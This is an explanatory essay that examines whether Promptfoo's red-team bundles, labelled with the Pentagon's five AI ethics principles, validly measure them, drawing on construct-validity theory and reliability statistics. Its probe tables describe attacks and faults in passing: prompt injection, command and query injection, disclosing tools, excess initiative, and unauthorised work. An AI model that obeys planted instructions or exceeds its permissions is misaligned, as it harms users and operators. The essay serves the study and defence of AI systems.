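# Do test suites named after AI ethics principles measure those principles?

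## How an ethics principle becomes a set of automated tests

An AI ethics principle is a short normative statement about how people should build or use artificial intelligence, or how an AI system should behave. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many lists of these principles, and the same few words recur, such as fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. Some software firms now sell automated test suites that use these words as headings. The software sends prompts to a developer's chatbot or AI agent, grades the replies, and reports a result under a heading such as "Reliable" or "Equitable". How well that result measures the system's reliability or fairness depends on how the firm turned the principle into tests and a score.

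The US Department of Defense adopted five AI ethics principles in February 2020. Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool, has a ready-made set of tests for each one. The official wording of the principles is short enough to compare with the tests line by line.

### The five principles

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the official text of five principles, which apply to both combat and non-combat functions. "Responsible" means that the department's personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Equitable" commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation well enough for their role, with methods, data sources and documentation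 that someone can audit. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life. "Governable" means that systems do what their designers intended and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage them or switch them off when they behave in unintended ways.

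An advisory panel to the Secretary of Defense had proposed slightly different wording in 2019, and some of the differences would matter to anyone designing a test. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* keeps human beings responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as their use, but the adopted text omits outcomes. The panel wanted tests of robustness, whereas the department chose effectiveness. The panel also tied bias to inadvertent harm to persons, a qualification the department dropped. It called its principles normative and said that one may override another in some contexts and that they apply differently to different uses of AI.

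The principles remain departmental policy in 2026, though the policy around them has changed. In January the department, now also called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. Under "Responsible AI", the strategy rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies may limit lawful military applications, and it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line. It neither mentions the five principles nor rescinds them. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered defence and intelligence agencies to update their AI policies again. The memorandum calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and of these terms only "reliable" is also among the 2020 principles.

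The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, still treats the principles as current. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 of that act requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI that covers compliance with the ethical principles. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in June, would go further and require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. It has not become law.

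### The Promptfoo bundles

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications built on large language models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, and said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used the tool. OpenAI plans to continue the open-source project and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo for open-source red teaming, which means testing a system with hostile or unexpected inputs. OpenAI distinguishes this from evals, which measure whether a system behaves as intended. The bundles for the defence principles are red-teaming tests.

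Promptfoo's basic unit is the plugin, which generates hostile inputs aimed at one type of weakness. *Red Team Plugins*, from Promptfoo, reports 157 available plugins. A plugin and its grading criteria form a probe, an automated test that sends inputs to a system and scores the outputs with a rule or a judge model. (Promptfoo's documentation uses "attack probe" more narrowly, for a single prompt.) A labelled suite is a bundle of probes whose results appear under the name of a principle.

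Promptfoo's *DoD AI Ethical Principles* lists the probes for each principle, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes nearly all of them in one line each. In plain words, the probes test for the following faults. An asterisk marks a probe that appears under two principles.

| Principle | Probes | Faults that the probes look for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 4 | Taking too much initiative\*; pursuing a measurable stand-in for the real goal without noticing the difference; going along with a user's false assumption; doing unauthorised or off-topic work\* |
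| Equitable | 5 | Bias by age; bias by disability; bias by gender; bias by race; content that promotes hate or discrimination |
| Traceable | 4 | False or misleading answers; spreading misinformation\*; citing sources that do not exist in the system's document store; making claims that nobody could verify even in principle |
| Reliable | 7 | Spreading misinformation\*; promoting unsafe practices; running operating-system commands for an attacker; letting an attacker alter database queries; fetching resources that should be off limits; opening up debugging functions; exhausting computing resources through excessive reasoning |
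| Governable | 8 | Taking too much initiative\*; doing unauthorised or off-topic work\*; obeying instructions planted in the material it processes; abandoning the operator's standing instructions; ignoring the limits of a user's role; giving a user functions above that user's privileges; giving a user data that the user has no right to see; disclosing which tools it can use |

That makes 28 entries but only 25 distinct probes. The probes for excess initiative and off-topic work appear under both Responsible and Governable, and the misinformation probe appears under both Traceable and Reliable, so a single bad answer can count against two principles. Promptfoo's configuration guide lists 13 of the 25 under security, including seven of the eight in the Governable bundle, so a Governable result rests mostly on security probes.

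Promptfoo links the official text to its probes through its own paraphrase, which changes who bears the duty. In the official text, the department's personnel exercise judgment and the department takes steps against bias. Promptfoo rewrites each principle as a requirement on AI systems. A responsible system keeps humans in control, a traceable one supports the auditing of its outputs, and a reliable one operates safely and securely under realistic conditions. Any automated test requires some such rewriting, because a probe can send prompts to a system but not to a department. The rewriting also changes what the principles cover. The official "Traceable" is largely about what personnel understand of the technology and how its makers developed it, while the probes under that heading look for invented or uncheckable statements in the system's answers. Promptfoo's one-line summary of "Responsible"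 also makes humans accountable for "AI outcomes", which is closer to the panel's 2019 wording than to the text the department adopted.

After this rewriting, "reliable" names an attribute of a system that nobody can observe directly, the way they can check the size of a file. Researchers in psychology and education call such an attribute a construct, and they have to infer it from things they can observe. Operationalisation is the step from the construct to the procedure that produces a number for it. For Promptfoo, this includes choosing the probes, writing the prompts, setting the grading criteria and deciding how to count results. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes similar work, translating ethical principles into "concrete benchmarks for each use case". Promptfoo starts from one fixed list of probes for every system and adapts the prompts to each system.

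### From one prompt to a line in a report

The probe for invented sources, in the Traceable bundle, shows each step from principle to automated test. Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers mechanics' questions from a library of maintenance manuals.

The tester begins with a configuration file that names the assistant as the target, selects the bundle and states the assistant's purpose. The stated purpose guides the writing of the prompts, and Promptfoo infers one if the tester leaves it out. A language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5, then writes the prompts, with a default of five per probe. For this assistant, they might be questions that invite it to cite a manual that the library does not contain. Promptfoo can also apply "strategies", which repackage the prompts to make them more likely to get past a system's defences.

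The software sends each prompt to the assistant and collects the answer. Promptfoo then grades the answer using configurable detectors and a judge model, which is a second language model that compares the answer with written criteria. The tester can adjust those criteria by adding example gradings or free-form guidance. Each example grading contains a sample answer, a pass or fail, a score and a reason. The guidance overrides the default criteria where the two conflict. In one example from the Promptfoo guide, a finance assistant may discuss funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice. Two testers could therefore both use the tool as intended but grade the same answer differently because they gave it different guidance.

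If the assistant invents a manual in one answer out of five, its pass rate on this probe is 80%. Passing a red-team probe means only that the target withstood the attack, according to DefectDojo's *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)*, a guide for users who import Promptfoo results into DefectDojo's software for tracking security flaws. DefectDojo merges all failures of one plugin against one target into a single finding with a count, so it would show this run as one finding with one occurrence instead of an 80% pass rate.

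The number of prompts behind a heading can be small. At the default of five prompts per probe, the Traceable bundle has 20 prompts, the Governable bundle has 40, and the 25 distinct probes together have 125, before any strategy adds modified versions. Promptfoo's example configurations for Responsible, Reliable and Governable specify strategies for defeating a system's safeguards, whereas those for Equitable and Traceable specify none, so the tool's general defaults apply. Promptfoo cautions in *LLM vulnerability types* that the success rate of attacks depends heavily on the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the choice of judge, and that readers should consider this when comparing results across tools or papers.

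The principle's name reappears at the last step, when Promptfoo reports the results. Its reports can group results by framework, and the frameworks include the defence principles, several security standards and the EU's AI Act. Under this grouping, an observation about one invented manual in five answers becomes part of the result for "Traceable". The report includes every framework the tool supports unless the tester narrows the list, so that heading can appear in a report on a bank's chatbot whose developers never considered the Pentagon's principles.

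### Three claims that a report may make

Someone who reads such a line could take it in three ways.

On the narrowest reading, one version of the system passed these probes on a single day, according to one judge. The judge may have misgraded an answer, but anyone with the saved prompts, answers and gradings can check.

A second reading is that the system is reliable, equitable, or traceable. This claim covers prompts that were never tested and users the test writers didn't imagine. Most people who see "Reliable" at the head of a column will probably read it this way, because that is what the word means in ordinary English.

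The reader may instead conclude that the organisation honours the principle. This reading is the closest to the official text of the defence principles, which consists largely of undertakings by the department. But this claim about the organisation can be true when the claim about the system is false, and vice versa. A department might take every reasonable step to reduce bias and still field a biased model, while a model might show no measurable bias even though nobody took any deliberate step to reduce it.

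Evidence about organisations also tends to come from sources other than model tests, such as audits, which can reveal problems that no set of prompts to a model would. The GAO auditors found that the office in charge of Responsible AI had problems with collaboration and staffing. They recommended that it define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where officials are supposed to settle Responsible AI issues. Eisner (2026) covered the same audit for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, and reported that, according to officials, the department's AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to its own guidelines.

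Promptfoo's wording fits more than one of these readings. The company offers its bundles as a way to "measure ethical and security risk with repeatable tests", which goes beyond counting passed probes. It heads the instructions "Scanning for DoD AI Ethics Alignment", which could refer to the system or to the organisation that runs it. The software produces only gradings and counts. What justifies concluding from passed probes that the system has the property, or that the organisation behind it honours the principle?

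## What construct validity is

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the named construct. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. An employer who uses a puzzle to choose workers can compare puzzle scores with later job performance, and a teacher can check that a spelling test draws fairly on the words in the course. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for tests of qualities such as anxiety or hostility, which have no comparable outcome or course content to check against.

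### Meaning from a network of relations

Two members of the committee, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which testing theorists still debate. They held that an investigator needs construct validation when no outside criterion or body of test content is fully adequate to define the quality being measured. Outside criteria often turn out to be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the psychiatrist saw the patient straighten a desk blotter. The number of incidents after release has a similar weakness as a criterion for an AI system's reliability, since it also depends on how many people use the system and how carefully anyone records its failures.

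Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct without a criterion gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of expected relations that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. In their example, a test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, although it would be expected to if it measured ambition. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the weak correlations.

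A suite that reports on "Reliable" would need the same kind of pattern. One might expect its score to drop when a developer removes the system's safeguards, to hold steady when a tester rewords the prompts, to agree roughly with other firms' tests of reliability, and to have little to do with how long or polite the answers are. These expectations are worth checking because any of them could fail. Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody can keep claiming a test reflects a construct when the results are repeatedly negative.

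They treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to put rough limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition doesn't involve such knowledge. Then at least 16% of the repeatable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Although that range is wide, the publisher of an AI test suite could work out a similar one, for instance by running the suite on many systems and correlating the scores with how readily each system refuses harmless requests.

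Construct validation works only if the people who rely on a test mean roughly the same thing by the construct. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. The "Traceable" heading can cause the same disagreement. An auditor who takes the official wording literally wants to know what personnel understand, and would reasonably be unpersuaded by even excellent evidence that Promptfoo's probes catch invented sources.

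### What can go wrong with a score

Cronbach and Meehl described constructs as attributes of people. Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick applied the principles of validity to any way of summarising consistent behaviour. He wrote that scores can describe objects and institutions as well as people, and gave a school's dropout rate as one example. That definition covers AI systems.

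Messick also held that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test. The same result may support one interpretation and fail to support another, so a question about whether a suite is valid has to specify the interpretation. For example, if the assistant that answers mechanics' questions from maintenance manuals passes every test in the Reliable bundle, that is some evidence that it resists attempts to tamper with its database queries, but much weaker evidence that mechanics can depend on its torque figures.

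Messick argued that every assessment faces two threats to the interpretation of its scores. The first is under-representation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. The second is irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. A poor reader scores too low for what they know on a science test that requires a lot of reading, while a pupil who has already seen the passage in a comprehension test scores too high. Irrelevant variance can also affect AI test suites. If a judge model fails correct answers because of their odd formatting, the suite is too hard for reasons unrelated to the principle. If the prompts have leaked into a model's training data, the suite is too easy for that model.

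People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wants pupils to have. Similarly, most of the probes in the Reliable bundle test for security weaknesses. Someone who takes "reliable" in its everyday sense may think these are irrelevant, but the defence principle explicitly includes security.

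### Validity as an argument

Messick asked for a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies both the interpretation and the use of a score. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, developed a method for building such an argument, first in a 1990 essay and most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes the method in two steps. The tester first states the intended interpretation and use of the scores, including every inference that leads from observed scores to decisions, and then examines how far evidence and theory support those inferences.

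*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, lists four inferences that lead from a person's performance on a task to a decision: that the examiner's score reflects the performance, that several scores together show how the person performs in the test setting, that performance in the test setting shows performance in real life, and that performance in real life justifies the decision. Any of these inferences may be wrong. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* lists five inferences for cases where the score stands for a theoretical construct.

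The method is attractive because it requires more support for broader claims. A company has little to justify if it says only "this version passed these 35 prompts", but if it says "this system is reliable", it must justify every inference from the test results to that claim. The approach is also used outside education. According to *The argument-based approach to validity*, it informs the US Food and Drug Administration's recent guidance on patient-focused drug development.

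### The objection that the attribute must exist

Some theorists think this attention to interpretation neglects the measuring instrument. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, the other questions validity theorists discuss may matter, but they concern how people find out whether a test is valid, or whether they should use it.

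On this view, even a strong correlation is not enough for validity. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated because both depend on the same electrical discharge, but measuring one does not measure the other. A matching network of relations is therefore evidence of validity but does not constitute it. A network with little detail can also fit more than one attribute. "Whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime" could describe intelligence or a comfortable upbringing. *Primacy of theory* traces the disagreement to the older philosophical question of whether one can speak meaningfully about an attribute without supposing that it exists.

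"Equitable" fits this definition poorly. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, and argues that technical definitions do not settle the boundaries of such a concept. "Equitable" seems an even clearer case, because calling a lending assistant equitable partly reports how it treats applicants and partly expresses approval, and nothing inside the software determines which differences in treatment deserve approval. It is also doubtful that equity is a single attribute. Promptfoo's heading groups separate probes for several kinds of bias, and a model could easily favour men without favouring the young. If the heading merely adds up such results, no underlying equity causes them, and the total is an index, like a figure for socioeconomic status computed from income, education and neighbourhood.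 One can still ask whether the gender probe detects gender bias, but whether the index has the right parts is a question of convention and usefulness.

Defenders of the argument-based view can reply that nobody has to claim a hidden cause. A publisher might claim only that, across a stated range of situations, the system treats comparable people alike at a stated rate. Whether it does so is a matter of fact, and most of the evidence for it concerns sampling. A publisher who does claim an underlying trait has added a causal premise to the argument and must support it like any other premise. Defenders also point out that causal claims are hard to establish, but critics answer that this difficulty is a poor reason to leave causation out of the definition of validity.

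## What "reliable" means and how it could be tested

On either view of validity, anyone checking whether a score measures reliability must first decide which property the word refers to. Writers on AI use it for several properties, and the assistant that answers mechanics' questions from maintenance manuals could have some of them but not others.

Engineers use "reliable" to describe performance over time. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an international standard that defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and "under given conditions". Accuracy is how close the assistant's answers come to the truth on a set of questions, without reference to a period. Robustness is how well performance holds up when circumstances change,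 such as when a mechanic misspells a part name or the manuals arrive in a new format. Consistency is whether repeating a question gets the same result. Security is how well the assistant withstands people who try to make it misbehave. An assistant that always gives the same wrong torque figure is consistent but inaccurate, and one that refuses every request is hard to attack but useless to a mechanic.

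Psychologists and educational testers also call a test reliable if it gives nearly the same score when repeated on an unchanged subject. The score under a "Reliable" heading can be unreliable in this sense. Suppose a tester runs the Reliable bundle twice on the same version of the assistant and gets 34 passes out of 35, then 29. The assistant may have answered differently, the tool may have written harder prompts the second time, or the judge model may have graded differently. The tester can separate these causes by rerunning the assistant on the saved prompts and then regrading the saved answers.

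### The Pentagon's sense and NIST's

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI and as the base for the others. "Valid" here means that someone has confirmed, with objective evidence, that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Validity in this sense is a property of the system, whereas construct validity is about how a score is interpreted. NIST puts accuracy and robustness under the same heading but treats "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. It is now revising the framework.

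The Department of Defense's "reliable" principle covers safety and security as well as effectiveness. Both this principle and NIST's definition tie reliability to an intended use and to the system's whole life. But NIST describes how a system performs, while the department promises "testing and assurance", so a system that failed at half its tasks would be unreliable by NIST's definition even if the department had tested it exactly as promised.

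*A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the department should adopt NIST's narrower term. Probasco gave the example of software that must recognise mobile missile carriers 99.99% of the time. The software is reliable if it maintains that rate over the years, rather than slipping to 98% and mistaking some carriers for vehicles such as buses. Protecting the software from hackers takes different expertise, deciding how a system should behave when it loses communications is another job, and engineers have to verify each of these separately. Probasco also wanted the department to adopt "robustness", because AI systems that do well under controlled conditions often fail outside them. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed that term, but the department replaced it with "effectiveness".

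Probasco summarizes NIST's sense of reliability as a question of consistency, which is slightly too loose. A system that was consistently wrong 40% of the time would fit that summary but would hardly "perform as required". The practical argument still seems right, and it applies to labelled suites too. Under the department's broad definition, a suite could consist entirely of good security tests and leave effectiveness untested.

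### What a direct test requires

Reliability engineers express reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that this presupposes a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. They think none of these exists yet for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or encounter web pages and instructions that its designers did not anticipate.

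This difficulty is serious for a general-purpose agent but much smaller for a system with an explicit, well-defined use, which the defence principle requires anyway. The owner of the maintenance assistant could define its use as answering workshop questions about one fleet of vehicles from the current manuals. The owner could then draw 300 real questions at random from the workshop's logs. Before seeing any answers, experienced mechanics would write down what counts as a failure, such as a wrong figure, a missing safety warning, or a refusal to answer a question the manuals cover. They would then check each answer against the manuals.

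Defining failure requires as much care as choosing the sample. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and report that 24 of its 50 original airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. The same agents had considerably higher measured accuracy on the 26 sound tasks.

Suppose the assistant gets all 300 questions right. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound for any number of trials. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

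| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

By default, Promptfoo uses five prompts for each probe and 35 for the whole Reliable bundle. The missile-carrier software would need about 30,000 correct identifications in a row to support its 99.99% figure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and it takes about 470 trials with only that one failure to bring the bound back to 1%.

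Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Aviation standards also require engineers to do assurance work while they develop the software, and the word "assurance" in the defence principle allows such evidence.

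The bound also depends on independent draws from the real workload, so asking one question 300 times tells the owner only about that question. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that with M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is v/M + q/(MN), where v measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and q measures the randomness of a single run. Extra runs of the same tasks shrink only the q term. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

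Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Prompts that one language model writes from one short description of the assistant probably resemble each other, so 35 of them may provide less evidence than 35 independent trials.

### Attacks and ordinary failures

An attack success rate is measured on different inputs, which a person or program wrote to cause a failure and may have kept rewriting until one worked. To convert it into a failure rate in use, a tester would need to know how often attacks happen.

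The overall failure rate is a × s + (1 − a) × f, where a is the share of inputs that are hostile, s is the share of attacks that succeed, and f is the failure rate on ordinary inputs. Suppose one question in 10,000 is hostile, 20% of attacks succeed, and the assistant gets 3% of ordinary questions wrong. Attacks then contribute 0.002 percentage points to an overall failure rate of about 3%. Blocking every attack would greatly improve the red-team result, but the mechanics would notice no difference. If half of all inputs were hostile, attacks would cause most of the failures.

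The share of prompts that are hostile is hard to estimate because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again. One successful attack can also do more damage than a thousand wrong answers. Both are good reasons to test attacks and report the result separately.

### Average success and success every time

Even on ordinary tasks, an average can hide a difference that users care about. Two assistants could each succeed in 80% of runs. Assistant A always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while Assistant B has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task. If each does every task five times, A gets all five runs right on 80% of the tasks, but B does so on only about 33% (0.8^5).

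Researchers call success on all k runs "pass^k". For B it equals the average success rate raised to the power k, because all its tasks are equally hard and its runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real runs are often not independent, so testers should measure pass^k directly.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or giving an employee access to an application. It checked the state of the databases after each run, so issuing the wrong refund counted as a failure even if the model's reply was polite. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 runs in 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded on all 20 runs in only 17.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% on all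 20 runs.

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have completed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. Its failures must therefore be mostly on particular tasks, which an employer could identify and give to someone else. Kimi-K3's failures are more scattered across tasks, which makes them harder to plan around.

Consistency is of little use if an agent rarely succeeds. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reconstruct circuits from experiments on their pins, and runs each of 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of the tasks, and on 38.9% when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3% with or without this guidance. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each scored almost the same in both runs, but only because they scored near zero each time.

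Success on all k runs is still an aggregate, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, and it can hide changes on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them, which would matter to a bank that relied on one of those tasks. Some of these declines are probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant.

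### Measuring agents on several dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, then tried to measure reliability along four dimensions, using 12 metrics in total. The dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is whether the agent's failures do limited harm.

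The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each model did every task five times under the same settings. The researchers also gave each model reworded instructions, made its tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a judge model searched the records for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

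They separate reliability from success in their metric for consistent outcomes. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence came closer to their actual success rate on average, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail.

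This unevenness suggests that "reliability" may not name a single attribute, because scores caused by one attribute would probably improve more or less together. The evidence is limited because it comes from two sets of tasks, each run with one software setup, and from models older than the GPT-6 family. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could, which may have made the models look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

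Studies differ somewhat on where agents are inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with a mean score of 0.87 out of 1, but were less consistent in the values they entered into those tools, with a mean of 0.69. For a tool that issues refunds, those values might include the refund amount.

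Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing instead of an optional setting. It drew on an earlier, 14-model version of the Rabanser study and presented the metrics as a way to put NIST's own definition of reliability into practice.

### The seven "Reliable" probes

Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their study, but Promptfoo's Reliable bundle consists largely of such attacks. The table compares each probe with safety, security and effectiveness, the three things the department will test under the defence principle.

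| Fault that the probe looks for | Part of the principle | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading misinformation | Safety | Whether honest questions get correct answers |
| Promoting unsafe practices | Safety | Whether correct instructions include the necessary warnings |
| Running operating-system commands for an attacker | Security | Whether legitimate commands work |
| Letting an attacker alter database queries | Security | Whether ordinary look-ups return the right record |
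| Fetching resources that should be off limits | Security | Whether the system finds the resources it should use |
| Opening up debugging functions | Security | Whether the system recovers from ordinary faults |
| Exhausting computing resources through excessive reasoning | Security, and indirectly effectiveness | Whether the system stays available when many people use it |

Five probes concern security and two concern safety. None directly tests effectiveness, which is whether the system does its job. The probe for excessive reasoning comes closest, because a system that has used up its resources cannot respond to users.

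In its one-line overview of "Reliable", Promptfoo asks for systems that are "safe, secure, and effective in intended contexts", but the statement introducing the probes, further down the same page, mentions only safe and secure operation. The probes for false answers and invented sources, which would be more useful to a mechanic, are in the Traceable bundle, and Promptfoo describes part of that bundle's purpose as testing "factual reliability".

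The suite does little more to test the rest of the principle. It covers the defined use only through the tester's description of the system's purpose, and no probe checks whether that description matches what people use the system for. Testing over the life cycle depends on the owner rerunning the suite after every change, and a single report cannot show that the owner does so. The bundle's example configuration includes no sample of real questions and no repeated runs of the same task.

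An assistant that answered every message with "I can't help with that" should pass all seven probes, even though it would never do its job. As a measure of reliability, the probes therefore suffer from under-representation, the fault Messick described in tests that are too narrow, and writing more prompts for the same probes would not fix it.

The best defence of the bundle starts from the engineers' phrase "under given conditions". If those conditions include attackers, a successful attack is a failure in use like any other. Probasco points out that military systems will face an enemy trying to exploit their weaknesses. A random sample of ordinary traffic would be a poor way to find those weaknesses. If one question in 10,000 is hostile, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one. An attacker who can alter database queries might also corrupt the records that every later answer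 depends on. Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their plans for future research describe resistance to attack as applying to all four of their dimensions.

This argument strongly supports including the security probes, especially for a military system or one open to the public, but it doesn't justify leaving out effectiveness, because soldiers and mechanics also rely on their systems when nobody is attacking. The value of the security probes also depends on what the system can do. An assistant with no access to a command line, a database or a network cannot run an attacker's commands, alter queries or fetch forbidden resources. Barring a grading error, it will pass the probes for those three attacks however bad its answers are.

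## What "equitable" means and why tests of it disagree

The owner of the maintenance assistant could settle most arguments about "reliable" by writing down what the assistant is for and what counts as a failure. This works less well for "equitable", because people who agree on a system's purpose can still disagree about how it should treat different groups.

The Defense Innovation Board chose "equitable" partly to avoid "fair". In the document supporting its 2019 proposal, the Board explains that the Department of Defense wants its fights to be unfair, since a large enough advantage may deter an enemy from starting one. It adds that "not all bias is bad", because a targeting system should be biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. The Board thought the principle might apply more to non-combat systems, such as those that help select people for promotion.

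### Six meanings

Suppose a military pay office uses a model to decide which travel claims to hold for inspection and which to pay at once. The model gives a short written reason for each decision. Someone who asks whether the model treats younger and older staff equitably could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | What it requires here | What a tester would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Two claims that differ only in the claimant's age get the same decision | Decisions on matched pairs of claims |
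| Equal error rates | The model makes each kind of mistake equally often for both age groups | Decisions, compared with a full inspection of every claim |
| Equal outcomes | The model holds the same share of each group's claims | The share of claims held in each group |
| Fair opportunity | Age makes no difference among people who are alike in whatever justifies a delay | Delays among people who are alike in that respect |
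| Absence of stereotypes | The written reasons contain no generalisations about younger or older staff | The text of the reasons |
| A duty to take steps | The office looked for unintended age bias and tried to reduce it | The office's records |

The department's phrase "deliberate steps" refers to the duty in the last row. The Board suggests steps such as checking where data came from, training the people who use a system, and giving personnel a way to dispute its results. It also counts reasonable privacy as part of equitability.

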